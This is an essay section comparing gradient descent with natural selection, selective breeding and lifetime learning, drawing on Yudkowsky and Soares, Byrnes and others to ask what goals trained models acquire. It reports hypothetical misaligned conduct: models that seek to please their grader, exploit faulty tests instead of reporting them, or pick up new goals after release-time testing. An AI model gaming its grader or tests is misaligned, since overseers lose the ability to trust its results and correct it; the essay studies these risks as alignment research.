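*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent*, an essay responding to the book, suggests that dog breeding is a better comparison. Breeders chose the conditions and the behaviour they wanted, as AI companies do, and most modern breeds rarely attack people unprovoked. According to the essay, this doesn't settle what a far more intelligent dog would want. Such a dog might prefer to replace people with ideal owners who never stop playing.

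### Whether gradient descent works like selection

Another reply is that natural selection changes only the genes behind an animal's rewards and learning rules, whereas gradient descent changes the network that produces the behaviour. Evolution could never reward a person at the moment they thought about having descendants, and genes may not be able to specify that thought. But a company can reward a model for a particular answer, and the update changes the computation that produced it. So people's indifference to fitness may result from limits of genes that gradient descent doesn't share.

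In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares accept the difference but draw a pessimistic conclusion from it. They argue that our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends, and that genes could achieve this most simply by making them real friends. The human genome has about 3 billion bases, or roughly 750 megabytes, and much of that is repetitive. Gradient descent can store far more detail. The language model Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, or about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each, over a thousand times the size of the genome. A network that large could learn how a friend talks in many situations without becoming friendly.

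The same capacity also lets a model represent what its trainers want. Any recent language model can define inclusive fitness, a concept that no genome contains. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* counts this among the important differences between AI training and natural selection. A model learns very early what people mean by honesty and helpfulness, which makes these concepts more likely to shape its motives. The essay grants that a model can understand a concept without caring about it. Pretraining also teaches the concept of a grader, so it makes reward-seeking easier to learn as well as the intended goal.

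Byrnes thinks AI training corresponds to a person's life rather than to evolution, and that the engineer takes evolution's place. Answering a question in CuriousApe11's *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), he says that evolution mostly designs an algorithm that learns within a lifetime, including its reward function. He places Yudkowsky and Soares closer to a school that includes Cosmides, Tooby and Steven Pinker and gives learning within a lifetime a smaller role. In *Reward Is Not Enough*, he expects advanced AI to choose its thoughts and actions by reinforcement learning as it runs, as he believes people do. If he is right, the relevant question about humans is whether they come to want what their brains reward. Contraception is weak evidence about that, because sex with contraception is still rewarding.

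People seem to pursue reward for its own sake only sometimes. Most refuse drugs that they know would be intensely rewarding. But Turner guesses that, offered either pizza without the pleasure of eating it or the pleasure without the pizza, most would choose the pleasure unless they were very hungry. If human learning is the better guide, we might expect artificial agents to have many goals, including reward. Such agents wouldn't necessarily be safe. According to the essay on selective breeding, the human brain rewards some people for humiliating others, but AI companies can choose rewards that evolution never would have.

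Training doesn't exactly match a human lifetime either. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, argues that it is closer to evolution, partly because neural networks have separate phases of training and use, while people don't. *Two notions of a goal* similarly points out that feedback changes people's goals even while they pursue them, whereas a model whose training has ended pursues its goals without feedback changing them. But a language model can still do something like learning after training ends. For example, if it sees three failed tests during a conversation, it may change its approach even though its weights stay the same.

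### Three ways to draw the comparison

These disagreements partly result from comparing different things. The table sets out three possible comparisons:

| Comparison | Outer process | Reward | Inner learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers choosing rewards | Engineers, or a search program, revising the reward between training runs | The score that the model receives in training | The model while training changes its weights |
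| Gradient descent on weights | Gradient descent, with the training score in the place of fitness | Whatever the trained network uses to judge its own plans, if anything | The trained network as it plans and acts |
| Learning in context | Training on many different tasks | Feedback in the conversation, such as test results, as the model interprets it | The model adapting during one conversation, with fixed weights |

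The comparison between evolution and engineers choosing rewards fits the work of Singh and colleagues and most of Byrnes's argument. The designer's objective corresponds to fitness, so the reward can differ from it. But someone still has to state the objective correctly, without mixing means and ends in the way Marklund and colleagues describe. One way to check is to ask whether each part of the objective would still be worth having if it led to nothing further.

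If gradient descent takes the place of evolution, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, even a perfectly stated objective doesn't determine what the model will pursue. The designer also has to choose training cases in which the intended goal and its likely substitutes call for different actions, as moving the coin does in CoinRun. This works poorly against a model that aims to please its grader, because such a model does what the designer wants whenever the grader is right. Højmark and colleagues add that punishing its lapses may only teach it what the grader rewards in those situations. Designers therefore also need to test the model with different beliefs about its grader and to correct grading errors, which reward pleasing the grader over pursuing the intended goal.

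A model that learns in context has to interpret its objective from instructions and feedback. It could take a failed test as evidence that the program is wrong or merely as a low score, and these interpretations call for different responses. A designer can state in advance that tests are evidence about whether the program works, and train the model to report a faulty test instead of exploiting it. The model may also acquire new goals after training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* expects this to become more common as AI systems gain better memory and communicate more with one another, much as culture has changed what people want without changing their genes. A test at release would miss any goals the model acquired later.
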